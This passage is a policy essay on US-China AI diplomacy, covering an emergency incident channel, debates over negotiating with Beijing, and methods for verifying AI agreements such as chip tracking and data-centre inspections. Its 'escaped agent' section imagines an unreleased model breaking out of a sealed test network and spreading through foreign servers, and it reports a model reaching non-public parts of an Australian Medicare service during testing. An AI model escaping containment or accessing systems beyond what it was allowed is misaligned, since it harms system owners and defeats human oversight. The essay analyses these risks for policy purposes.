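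AI laboratories are usually the first to know when their models are misused. If an American company caught criminals using its model to attack hospitals and closed their accounts, the criminals could switch to a Chinese model the same day. If the American company sent the Chinese company a direct message describing the criminals' methods, the warning might arrive before they did. American antitrust law need not prevent such warnings, since the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to violate it.

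Chinese law is a bigger obstacle. Since September 2021, companies in China have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. The same rules forbid anyone from giving details of an unpublished flaw to foreigners other than the product's maker. A Chinese laboratory that learned of a flaw in American software could therefore warn its maker, but not an American AI laboratory. An American laboratory that reported a flaw in a Chinese company's product would have to expect the Chinese government to learn of it.

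The laboratories also distrust one another. Anthropic would have to exchange information with Alibaba and Moonshot, which it accuses of using fraudulent accounts to copy Claude. Companies that release open-weight models can't monitor how people use downloaded copies, so many Chinese developers would have less to report than American ones. The AI passages of the September statements contain nothing about information sharing between laboratories.

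### How the incident channel would work

A warning system needs a triggering event, a sender, a message and a response. The governments have published almost nothing about these. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found in mid-November that public statements didn't specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, had noted some of the same gaps the day after the summit.

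Bessent's original proposal covered incidents that could affect national security, which leaves each government to decide what qualifies. A 1971 U.S.-Soviet agreement was more exact, requiring immediate notice of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. A nuclear explosion is hard to mistake for anything else, whereas an AI agent inside a foreign server might be a failed experiment, a spy's tool or the start of an attack. If the threshold for reporting is too low, important messages will be lost among reports of minor bugs, but if it is too high, each side can always find a reason not to report.

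Before a government can warn another about an AI incident, its own laboratories must report the incident to it. Chinese rules that took effect in November 2025 give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious cyber incident. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives AI developers 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Neither rule was written for international warnings. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's department has led the American side of the talks, but a finance ministry is an odd place for a line that needs staff at all hours to send and receive messages.

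A message could follow the list that Qi proposed for a military channel, from the time of the event to the steps taken to contain it. Written messages would be safer than calls. The Cold War hotline began as a teleprinter link, partly because leaders could misunderstand each other in a hurried conversation through interpreters.

At a minimum, the receiver should confirm receipt of the message, pass it to the people who run the threatened systems, and report back what they find. The sender would also like the receiver to hold off on retaliating, which is harder to promise. Earlier crises give some reason to doubt that anyone would answer. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, Chinese officials did not return American diplomats' calls for hours. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart after the United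 States shot down a Chinese balloon.

Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, according to EconoTimes, that the two countries have neither shared criteria for notifying each other nor a common understanding of how to respond. Without these, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hinder even those.

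The timing of the channel is also uncertain. A week after the summit, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described it as a proposal. In November, Bessent said the two countries had agreed on it and were establishing it.

### An escaped agent

Suppose an American laboratory is testing how well an unreleased model can hack. The test network is meant to be sealed, but the model finds a flaw, reaches the internet and begins breaking into servers to get more computing power. It leaves behind programs that continue the work, and together they take control of three servers an hour. One of the servers belongs to a port operator in Ningbo. After six hours the laboratory notices and shuts the model down, but the programs keep spreading.

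By then the port has lost six servers. Its engineers can see that the attack comes from American addresses. If this happens during a quarrel over Taiwan, Chinese officials may conclude that the American military is preparing to close the port.

Now the laboratory has to tell its government, which has to decide whether the event qualifies and what to send. If this takes eight hours, the port will have lost 14 servers by the time the message arrives, compared with seven if it takes one hour. The table shows what each part of a warning would do for the Chinese engineers and what their government could learn from it about the American laboratory.

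| Part of the warning | Use to the receiver | What it reveals about the sender |
|---|---|---|
| "This is an accident, and an AI agent caused it" | Makes retaliation less likely | An American model can escape a test and break into real systems without human help |
| Times and network addresses | Lets engineers find and block the programs | How fast the agent works and which data centres the laboratory uses |
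| Traces of the programs | Helps engineers clean infected servers | Some of the agent's methods |
| The software flaws it used | Lets engineers close them | Whether the model can find flaws nobody knew about, and a means of attacking anyone who hasn't closed them |
| How the agent escaped | Helps Chinese laboratories avoid the same mistake | Weaknesses in the laboratory's own security |
| The model's design and training | None in an emergency | Trade secrets |

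The first line is the most important for preventing a war, but sending it would reveal information. A Chinese analyst who knew that no public model could do this would learn that the laboratory had a more capable model than any it had released, and roughly how much more capable. Eighteen break-ins in six hours would reveal the model's minimum ability, but not its limit. Knowing that an AI system can do something may also encourage a rival to try, much as Soviet engineers could build their own locks once they knew the idea.

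But the port's engineers could use their own records of the attack to work out the times, many of the methods and perhaps the flaws, so a warning about a system that the agent has already entered would give them less new information than the table suggests. A warning sent before the agent reaches China would give away more, because the Chinese would have no records of their own, but it would also do more good. The laboratory would therefore be most tempted to stay silent when a warning could prevent all of the damage.

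The sender could limit the loss by leaving out the last two items and the laboratory's name. It could also report software flaws to the software's maker instead of the Chinese government, although the port's systems would then take longer to repair. None of these choices would help a Chinese developer train a better model, whereas a shared hacking test might.

A government could also give a false warning, blaming an escaped agent for its own deliberate attack on the port. The Chinese side would have only its records to judge by. If the programs had attacked the cranes first and ignored easier targets, the claim of an accident would be hard to believe.

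Something like the first part of this example has already happened. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during internal training and testing. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patient records. Information Age, an Australian publication, reported that the Australian government did not hear about the incident until September. A channel between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia, and it would not have helped China in a similar case with the same three-month delay at the company.

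### Shenzhen, November 2026

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use their next meeting to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". This went further than the September texts, which mentioned only views on risks and benefits. EconoTimes points out that China's public summary had not listed either subject. Six days after the speech, the United States tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad.

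Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC afterwards that they had discussed SI and thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails", but had not gone into a definition. In September he had been reluctant to add any guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, so the phrase is a change of tone, but it commits neither side to anything. A minimum could mean a ban on AI in nuclear command, a test before every release or just the incident channel. On the same day Trump said he would not allow strong regulation to suppress the technology, which Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted with Xi's call for human control.

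The next day, Bessent gave a more definite account in a CNBC interview reported by AsiaOne. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with SI, and that SI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Later in the interview he put it more narrowly, saying that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

The narrow version would let an officer launch 80 drones that each then choose their own targets, because a human was involved in starting the operation. The broader version might not, because the drones make military decisions after launch. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", the standard that Biden and Xi set for nuclear weapons in 2024. An officer who approves every target a computer proposes, at one every few seconds, is involved but hardly in control. Bessent also did not say what makes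 an action "major", and a collision between two drones near Taiwan could start a crisis even if nobody would have classed it as major.

But the understanding he described covers much more than nuclear weapons. If both militaries took even the narrow version seriously, neither could let a computer start a war.

China's account of the meeting does not confirm it. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". That is compatible with what Bessent described, but the article presents the idea as Xi's view, not as an agreement, and does not mention military action or guardrails. Chinese leaders may have agreed in private and preferred not to publish it, or they may have agreed only to the general principle,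 which Bessent then made more specific. After the summit in September, the White House had likewise announced a shared decision to use the term "super intelligence", but Chinese officials did not use it in their own text.

### The November round and the meeting in Miami

It is unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place as a separate meeting. Two days before the presidents met, the governments had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports only Bessent's speech, though its headline might suggest that officials had already met by 11 November. The presidents did discuss AI in Shenzhen, and their governments could count that as the promised exchange. Neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's interview mentions a session in which officials compared methods for testing models. A conversation between presidents can't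 replace such a session, because the unfinished parts of the channel have to be worked out by people who know how incidents happen.

Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of the year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne lists two trade issues for the meeting: the planned tariff cuts and the future of a tariff truce that expires in January. AI could still come up. In Shenzhen, the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for what they call a relationship of strategic stability, but Xinhua does not give a date for the plan or say whether it will include AI.

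## The arguments for and against negotiating with a hostile power

The two governments have so far promised each other little more than talks, and Americans disagree about whether even talks are wise. Semafor found that the disagreement crosses party lines when it collected senators' views on the planned talks in May 2026. James Lankford, a Republican, supported them. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to them but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner" and thought talks would probably involve the theft of intellectual property.

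Few sceptics reject all contact, so most of the dispute is about what the talks should cover and where they should lead. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, welcomes talks but advises the United States to sign nothing. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire, who led policy on China and AI at the National Security Council under Biden, accepts a narrow dialogue if Washington tightens chip controls at the same time. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) goes further and opposes any agreement that would limit AI.

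### What the United States could gain

American officials can learn from talks what China is building and where it is struggling. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. Chu said in July that talking is "how we get visibility" into China's successes and failures. She added that if Americans stayed away, they would find it harder to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them.

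How much the two sides learn from talks depends on who attends. The mismatched delegations in Geneva in 2024 were a poor start. Even experts can miss a lot. Siegfried Hecker toured Chinese weapons laboratories in 1994 without learning that his hosts were testing a nuclear device that week. Talks are better at revealing how well officials understand a danger. Sheehan (2026) writes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that Americans can't simply believe a Chinese official who claims to take a risk "very seriously", but that a longer discussion often shows whether anyone has thought hard about it.

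China would learn from the talks too, and it might learn more than the United States on technical questions. Americans can already download and test most of China's best models, while the strongest American models are closed and some are still unreleased. Chu's argument also has a practical drawback, since former American officials who publicly describe talks as a way to find weaknesses to exploit give Beijing good reason to send delegates who don't know of any.

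Supporters also point out that both governments fear criminals and terrorists with powerful AI. *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress* (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes Democratic Representative James Walkinshaw as saying that the Chinese Communist Party doesn't want rogue agents hacking its water authorities "any more than we do". According to Tsinghua CISS, the chair's statement at the World AI Conference in Shanghai called for closer cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and transnational criminals. The Center for American Progress argues that an AI system that caused chaos across China could also threaten the Party's own hold on power.

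Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, explains why one country can't stop criminals from misusing AI on its own. Criminals can look for the least restrictive model in either country, which Chan calls "safety arbitrage". Suppose an American model blocks 99 of every 100 requests for help with a cyberattack and a Chinese model blocks 80. Criminals will use the Chinese model, and 20 of every 100 requests will succeed, however much the American company improves its safeguards. If the Chinese company starts blocking 95, only five will succeed. Chan recommends common guidelines for safeguards, exchanges of information about people who try to misuse models, and a hotline that could help when an attacker in one country makes an attack look as if it came from the other.

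McGuire accepts that a biological weapon made with AI would threaten both countries, but believes Beijing worries more about falling further behind. Guidelines on refusals would also do little about open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards. Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese contributor to the same Brookings collection, expects criminals to turn to whichever country regulates AI least, and so wants the two governments to extend any understanding to other countries.

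Another argument is that contact now will make a later crisis easier to manage. On a visit to Beijing in September 2025, Representative Adam Smith warned that AI, drones and cyber weapons were changing so fast that either side could misjudge the other's capabilities, according to Arab News' *US lawmaker warns of military ‘misunderstanding’ risk with China*. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* recommends building channels before the risks get worse. Even McGuire thinks a dialogue could establish relationships that would help in serious negotiations later.

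China's past behaviour is the main reason to doubt that an official channel would work when it is most needed. China suspended climate talks in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan, and its officials have been slow to answer American calls in several crises. Unofficial contact seems to last longer. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits the Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue with helping to prepare the Geneva meeting. That meeting achieved little, but the experts kept talking during the two years when their governments did not.

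### Bargaining from a lead

In his May interview with CNBC (2026), Bessent credited the talks to the American lead, saying he did not think the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were "this far ahead of us". A trailing country has reason to listen, because it may learn something and because the leader's models could endanger it.

But a trailing country also has reason to refuse any limit that would keep it behind. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which would have halted its own weapons programme before the Americans gave up their bombs. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to likewise reject any agreement to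 slow AI development that would leave it permanently in second place. A lead may therefore be more useful for starting talks than for getting the other side to accept limits.

McGuire concludes the opposite, that the American lead is still too small. He sees three ways Washington could get serious commitments from Beijing: loosen chip controls and hope that China behaves well, wait for an AI disaster to frighten Chinese leaders, or use "maximum pressure" to widen the lead until China fears American AI enough to want limits on both sides. He prefers the last. Writing before the May summit, he estimated the lead at eight months and thought much tighter controls could extend it to 18 or 24. He also expected China to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026.

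If tighter controls cut Chinese progress to half the American pace, the American lead would grow by half a month every month and take 20 months to go from eight months to 18. During those 20 months, at the pace METR measured in 2026, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would double more than five times. If the lead is closer to three months, as comparisons of open-weight and closed models suggest, reaching 18 would take 30 months. McGuire responds that an agreement signed sooner would be worthless because China would break it.

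His plan also assumes that a much weaker China would comply with an agreement because superior American models could catch it cheating. He writes that any agreement made today would be "impossible to verify", but he doesn't explain how better models would change that.

Pressure might also make Chinese leaders more reckless. Brundage and Werner argue in *America First Meets Safety First* (2025) that if the Party came to see American AI as a threat to its rule, it might cut corners on safety, bring forward plans to invade Taiwan or merge its AI companies into a single national champion. They advise Washington to keep competing but assure Beijing that it does not want to use AI to undermine the Party's authority. Beijing would find that assurance hard to believe if it came with a policy designed to make China afraid.

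### What the sceptics fear

McGuire believes that Beijing wants talks mainly to get chips, citing Chinese complaints about export controls in Geneva. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the meeting similarly and says the United States should reject any "chips for safety" deal. Most supporters of talks agree and would keep chips off the agenda. The record since May partly supports this approach. American officials said that chip controls did not come up at the September meeting in New York, and the government tightened its rules on rented computing power in November. Reuters did report that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips on the day Bessent announced the talks, as Lawder notes. But officials had changed the rule for such sales in January, before the two countries agreed to talk, and Bessent said he knew nothing about the approvals.

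Dodge and Hochberg suspect that China wants to slow the leader down. They argue that China is behind in chips and leading models, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. They also expect American courts to enforce an agreement that the Chinese Communist Party would let Chinese companies ignore.

If Beijing wanted a joint slowdown, September 2026 was an excellent time to pursue one, because several leaders of American AI companies were calling for slower development. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry instead rejected the idea and Chinese state media called it a "Cold War playbook". Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. This is good evidence that Beijing was not trying to obtain a joint slowdown. But Dario Amodei's proposal also called for holding China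 back, so the evidence doesn't rule out that China would welcome an American slowdown that left Chinese companies free.

China could also use talks to gather intelligence. Dodge and Hochberg say that Cold War treaties let a dishonest party learn about the other side's weapons while it hid its own. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, says China is "deliberately trying to steal AI models" (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration’s Actions to Stop China’s AI Theft*, 2026). The best way to limit this risk is to choose topics that reveal little, such as incident warnings. Theft would continue with or without talks, but visits to laboratories or joint work on unreleased models would give China another opportunity.

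Critics also fear that talks will make Washington complacent. After the May summit, Burnham (2026), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, warned that the friendly language of "strategic stability" should not distract the United States from arming Taiwan and tightening chip controls. R Street worries that a dialogue could gradually turn into binding limits, citing the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the battleships of five powers, including the United States and Japan. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave and then built warships without regard to the limits, while the other powers had spent years planning their fleets around them.

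The naval case is less clear than R Street suggests. The treaty allowed Japan only three-fifths of the American battleship tonnage, so it restrained the weaker power more. American codebreakers read Japan's telegrams during the negotiations and learned that Tokyo would accept this ratio, which supports the argument that talks can yield intelligence. For much of the following decade, the United States also built fewer ships than the treaty allowed because Congress did not want to pay for them. Complacency was a problem, but the treaty was only one cause. Today a government could guard against complacency by continuing to strengthen its defences while it talks, as the November chip rule shows.

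### The Soviet biological weapons programme

All the other objections share the concern that China won't keep its word. Kharon quotes Moolenaar saying of the trade truce with China that "they don't live up to their commitments". Dodge and Hochberg cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of arms control treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the hardest test because it shows what can happen when a rival cheats and nobody can check.

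The Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. This was easy because the treaty provided for no inspections. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union could veto an investigation there.

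In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected the real cause, but Western governments did not learn how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was until Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the Biological Weapons Convention.

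This history weakens the argument from shared threats, because a government can fear a danger and still accept it for a military advantage. The Soviet Union had as much reason as anyone to fear an epidemic, yet it made anthrax near one of its own cities and lied when the anthrax escaped.

It is less clear how much the treaty harmed the United States. President Richard Nixon had renounced American biological weapons in 1969, more than two years before the treaty, partly because they added little to the power of a country with nuclear weapons. The United States would probably have had no such weapons in the 1980s even if the Soviet Union had never signed. The greater harm may have been that Americans knew too little to prepare defences. An AI agreement could do much more harm, because a country that held back its best models would give up great military and commercial value. R Street adds that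 a research programme that obeyed an AI treaty would look the same from outside as one that broke it.

The damage from cheating depends on what the honest side has given up. Let G be what a country gains if both sides keep an agreement, and C what it loses if the other side secretly breaks it. The agreement is worth making if the chance of secret cheating is below G/(G + C). For a joint pause in AI development, suppose G is 10 and C is 30. The pause is worthwhile if the chance of cheating is below 25%. For an incident channel, suppose G is 10 and C is 1, because a country that sends warnings and receives none loses only a little information. The channel is worthwhile if the chance of cheating is below about 91%. These numbers are invented, but they show why someone who thinks China will probably cheat can oppose a pause and still want a channel.

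Supporters of stronger agreements answer that such agreements don't require trusting Beijing. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, under which each side holds back only if it is confident the other must do so too. A Cold War precedent is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which the Soviet Union destroyed more than 1,800 missiles while American inspectors checked. The biological treaty had no inspectors, so it is a strong warning against unverified limits but a weaker one against limits each side can check.

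### How the talks look from Beijing

Many Chinese officials and commentators suspect that the United States talks about AI safety in order to contain China. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites an opinion piece in Chinese state media that accused the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. *MAD problem* reports that some people in China fear that sharing safety data is a ruse to take Chinese technology, while Blumenthal fears the reverse. The article also cites Tong Zhao, an arms control expert at Carnegie, who says Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior rival.

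American writers have given Chinese officials some reason for suspicion. McGuire writes that maximum pressure is meant to make China negotiate from weakness, and Dodge and Hochberg call for denying China as much AI capability as possible. These writers don't represent the American government, but Bessent does, and he has said that he wants to put American values into the world's AI rules. Lim (2026) writes in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that Beijing wants an equal role in setting the standards.

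Anthropic's handling of Mythos, a general-purpose model that is exceptionally good at finding software flaws, probably strengthened the suspicion. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, report that Anthropic shared the model with a group that has grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, so they could repair their systems. It refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Anthropic had good reason to keep a model so capable of hacking from a country whose spies attack American networks. But from Beijing, it looked as if the Americans had found flaws in software that everyone uses and helped only their friends repair them.

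One condition in the CCTV post about the talks follows from this suspicion. The United States must show that the same rules bind American companies, including through independent audits, before it asks China to restrict its models. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has met much of this condition through the state investigations of OpenAI and the Illinois audit law. These measures may not satisfy Beijing while the federal framework for releasing models stays secret.

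Chinese officials have asked for talks despite the suspicion. Before the May summit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, called for a "race to the top" on safety and said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", according to AI Safety in China. Each government can read the other's interest in safety as sincere or tactical, and the evidence often fits both readings. During the Cold War, this kind of doubt helped justify cheating. Soviet biological weapons scientists later said their superiors had told them that the Americans were also breaking the treaty banning such weapons.

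### Chips, Taiwan and access to American models

Linkage means making progress on one issue depend on another. Negotiators use it when one side has little to gain from the first issue alone. It could give Beijing a reason to accept limits on AI, but each added issue requires its own concessions.

| Issue | If negotiators link it to AI safety | If they keep it separate |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | China gains from a deal, but its companies get the means to catch up. Its safety efforts could fade once the chips arrive. | The United States keeps its controls, but China has less reason to accept limits. |
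| Taiwan | AI safety has to wait for the hardest dispute between the two countries. | Talks can start sooner, but Beijing can still break them off over Taiwan. |
| Access to American models | Chinese banks and power companies can repair flaws sooner, but the PLA might use the same model for attacks. | Flaws in software that only Chinese organisations use may stay open longer. |
| Chinese open-weight models | Washington can seek limits on models that anyone can download, but Beijing will see an attack on its industry. | Dangerous models may spread while the two sides talk. |

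MacCarthy and Schonander would keep chips, open-weight policy and access to American models out of the talks. They want officials and engineers to exchange methods for finding and reducing specific risks, without either side having to offer anything else in return. Sheehan adds that safety work needs sustained effort, so a government that did it only in return for chips would do it badly. Kelly, who has met Chinese experts for the American non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, likewise insists in *Ahead of Beijing* that working together on shared risks "is not a concession".

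Salib, by contrast, argues that the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to win a mutual agreement to slow development. This would let Washington press for limits that China would otherwise refuse. But China might retaliate, as it did in 2025, when it answered American trade measures by restricting exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The threat would also confirm the Chinese suspicion that American talk of AI safety is a means of containing China.

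Washington can't set the agenda alone. A Fudan University analysis of what the May summit meant for AI governance begins with chips, which suggests that Chinese experts see the two subjects as connected. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls that earlier talks turned into exchanges of grievances or collapsed over unrelated issues. American politicians also link AI governance to chips. In September 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues urged Trump to negotiate a formal agreement on frontier AI with Xi, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes Senate Democrats pressing Trump that same month over his dealings with Xi while Washington argued about chip controls.

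### AI safety in parallel

Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, proposes an approach without bargaining that he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country makes its own AI safer because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. The two governments meet to exchange warnings and testing methods and to learn about each other's precautions. A binding agreement would be a bonus. MacCarthy and Schonander say the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons worked this way, because each country had its own reasons to keep humans in control and the two negotiated only when and where to say so.

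This approach meets several of the sceptics' objections. China makes no promises that it could break, the United States accepts no limits, and chip sales are not part of the deal. Exchanging technical methods is still risky. Sheehan suggests weighing how much a method would improve safety against how much it would improve capability, and would probably share one that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, even with an adversary. The rule is sensible but hard to apply, because nobody can reliably measure either percentage before sharing a method. A small average gain in capability could also hide a large gain in a dangerous skill such as hacking.

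Sheehan's argument can be tested against Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released three months after the article. To limit misuse, the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data, although no agreement with the United States required this. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. This method also suits an open-weight model better than training it to refuse, because users can strip out refusals more easily than they can add knowledge the model never learned.

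But the previous model, Kimi K3, had scored only 33% on the test. Moonshot therefore gave up about a sixth of the improvement when it released the new model for anyone to download. The released model was still far more dangerous than Kimi K3, though less dangerous than it could have been.

The case also doesn't prove that Moonshot acted without regard to the United States. Earlier in the year American officials had considered action against Chinese open-weight models, and the company may have hoped to avoid it. Moonshot also had a warning from its own model, Kimi K3, which the German Marshall Fund lists among the models that acted outside the limits of safety tests that summer. Self-interest, American pressure and alarm at the model's behavior could each have led to the same decision.

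Parallel action is weakest where one careless company can undo the work of the others. A criminal who found Kimi K3.1 Pro too limited could instead download Zhipu's open-weight model, which was already about as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits. By limiting its model, Moonshot would lose some customers who wanted those skills for legitimate security work, without making attacks much harder. A company in that position has less reason to hold back next time, unless its competitors have to do the same.

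## How an agreement could be checked without exposing secrets

A company or government has more reason to hold back if it can confirm that its rivals are doing the same. Confirming this usually requires inspecting the rivals' laboratories or data centres, where inspectors may learn much more than whether the rivals are cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this problem is the main reason countries seldom agree to limit their weapons, even when an agreement would save both sides money.

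### When inspection helps an attacker

An inspection thorough enough to catch cheating may also show the inspecting country how to attack. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the inspected country must be open enough to deter secret cheating, but not so open that the other side would rather use what it learns to attack or outbuild it than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating requires more openness than is safe, no deal is possible, even though both countries would prefer one to an arms race.

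Their model shows how much openness it takes to deter cheating. Let p be the chance that a secret violation succeeds in a given period, and q the chance that inspectors detect one that hasn't yet succeeded. T is how much better off a cheater is after succeeding than after being punished, and S is the most the deal can offer a country for complying. If cheating itself uses no resources, q must be at least p(T/S − 1)/(1 − p). With T = 10 and S = 4, inspectors need a 17% chance of detection when p is 10%, and 38% when p is 20%. So the faster a country can turn a violation into an advantage, the more it has to let the other side see. That is a problem for AI agreements, because a few months can matter a great deal in AI.

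Coe and Vaynman find the same problem in several arms races. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because they would have revealed its weaknesses, but the great powers could still limit battleships because spies could count them. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors because it feared that the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. It did so even though it had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic hawks can block treaties mainly because the other side refuses inspections strict enough to satisfy them, while other scholars blame domestic politics itself for the shortage of treaties.

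Suppose the United States and China agree to limit large training runs, and one Chinese data centre both trains chatbots for a company and analyses satellite images for the PLA. Both jobs use the same chips, so an American inspector can't confirm that the company obeys the limit just by counting chips. The inspector needs to know what the chips are computing, and might then learn which ships the PLA is looking for and how well it finds them. Even a walk around the building would show where the power and cooling enter, which would help anyone planning to disable the data centre.

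American cloud companies also serve the Pentagon, so the United States would face the same problem. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma that governments want to restrain military uses of a technology without giving up its civilian ones. As one remedy, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors can enter without seeing it. But the military would still need its own data centre, and could train the forbidden model there.

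### Counting chips and watching power use

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to check that known data centres are used as their owners declare and that nobody has a large hidden one.

Counting chips helps with both and reveals little except who owns how many. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner. They expect that further work could trace all but roughly a million of the rest. New chips are easier to follow because few factories can make them. But as China makes more of its own, a full count will require access to Chinese factories or their records.

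Satellites can search for hidden data centres without anyone's permission. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks too large for the building. One automatic classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Electricity records are also limited, because a steady 10-megawatt load could come from a factory or a cryptocurrency mine.

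These limits are too loose for the strictest agreements that researchers have proposed. Koopmanschap and Barten compare several proposals, including one that would ban training runs above 10^25 operations and another that would ban those above 10^24. A site with slightly fewer than 10,000 H100s, which satellites might miss, could perform 10^25 operations in about a month at 40% of full speed. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government trying to hide its chips could keep 10,000 to 100,000 of them at a secret site. They rely on public research, but intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

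### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors can visit a data centre and compare the serial numbers on its chips with a declared list. They only need to check a random sample from the list. If 5% of the listed chips are missing, a sample of 60 will include at least one of them about 95% of the time. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates such visits as highly effective but invasive, because inspectors also see the building's layout and equipment.

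Visits can still fail. In 2026 American prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers with copied labels in place of the ones they had shipped. Inspectors can also visit only the sites they know about. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency inspected Iraq's declared nuclear facilities and missed its secret weapons programme.

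Avellar and Grunewald suggest a way to check that chips are still in the country without visiting the data centre. The owner would have to send a few randomly chosen chips to an American embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours. This reveals nothing about what the chips are used for. It should also cause little disruption, since data centres already replace about nine of every 2,000 chips a year because of faults. The proposal is meant for chips exported from America. In an agreement between equals, the chips would probably have to go to a neutral laboratory.

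Staff may know about a secret project that inspectors can't find. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively ready to use, but can't say how well they would work against a determined government. A Chinese engineer who told foreigners about a state project would risk far more than an American who spoke to a newspaper. These methods would therefore probably reveal more about the United States than about China.

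*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed them, and that giving inspectors generous access could often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. But a government will refuse that kind of access to a building where it keeps secrets.

### Reports from the hardware

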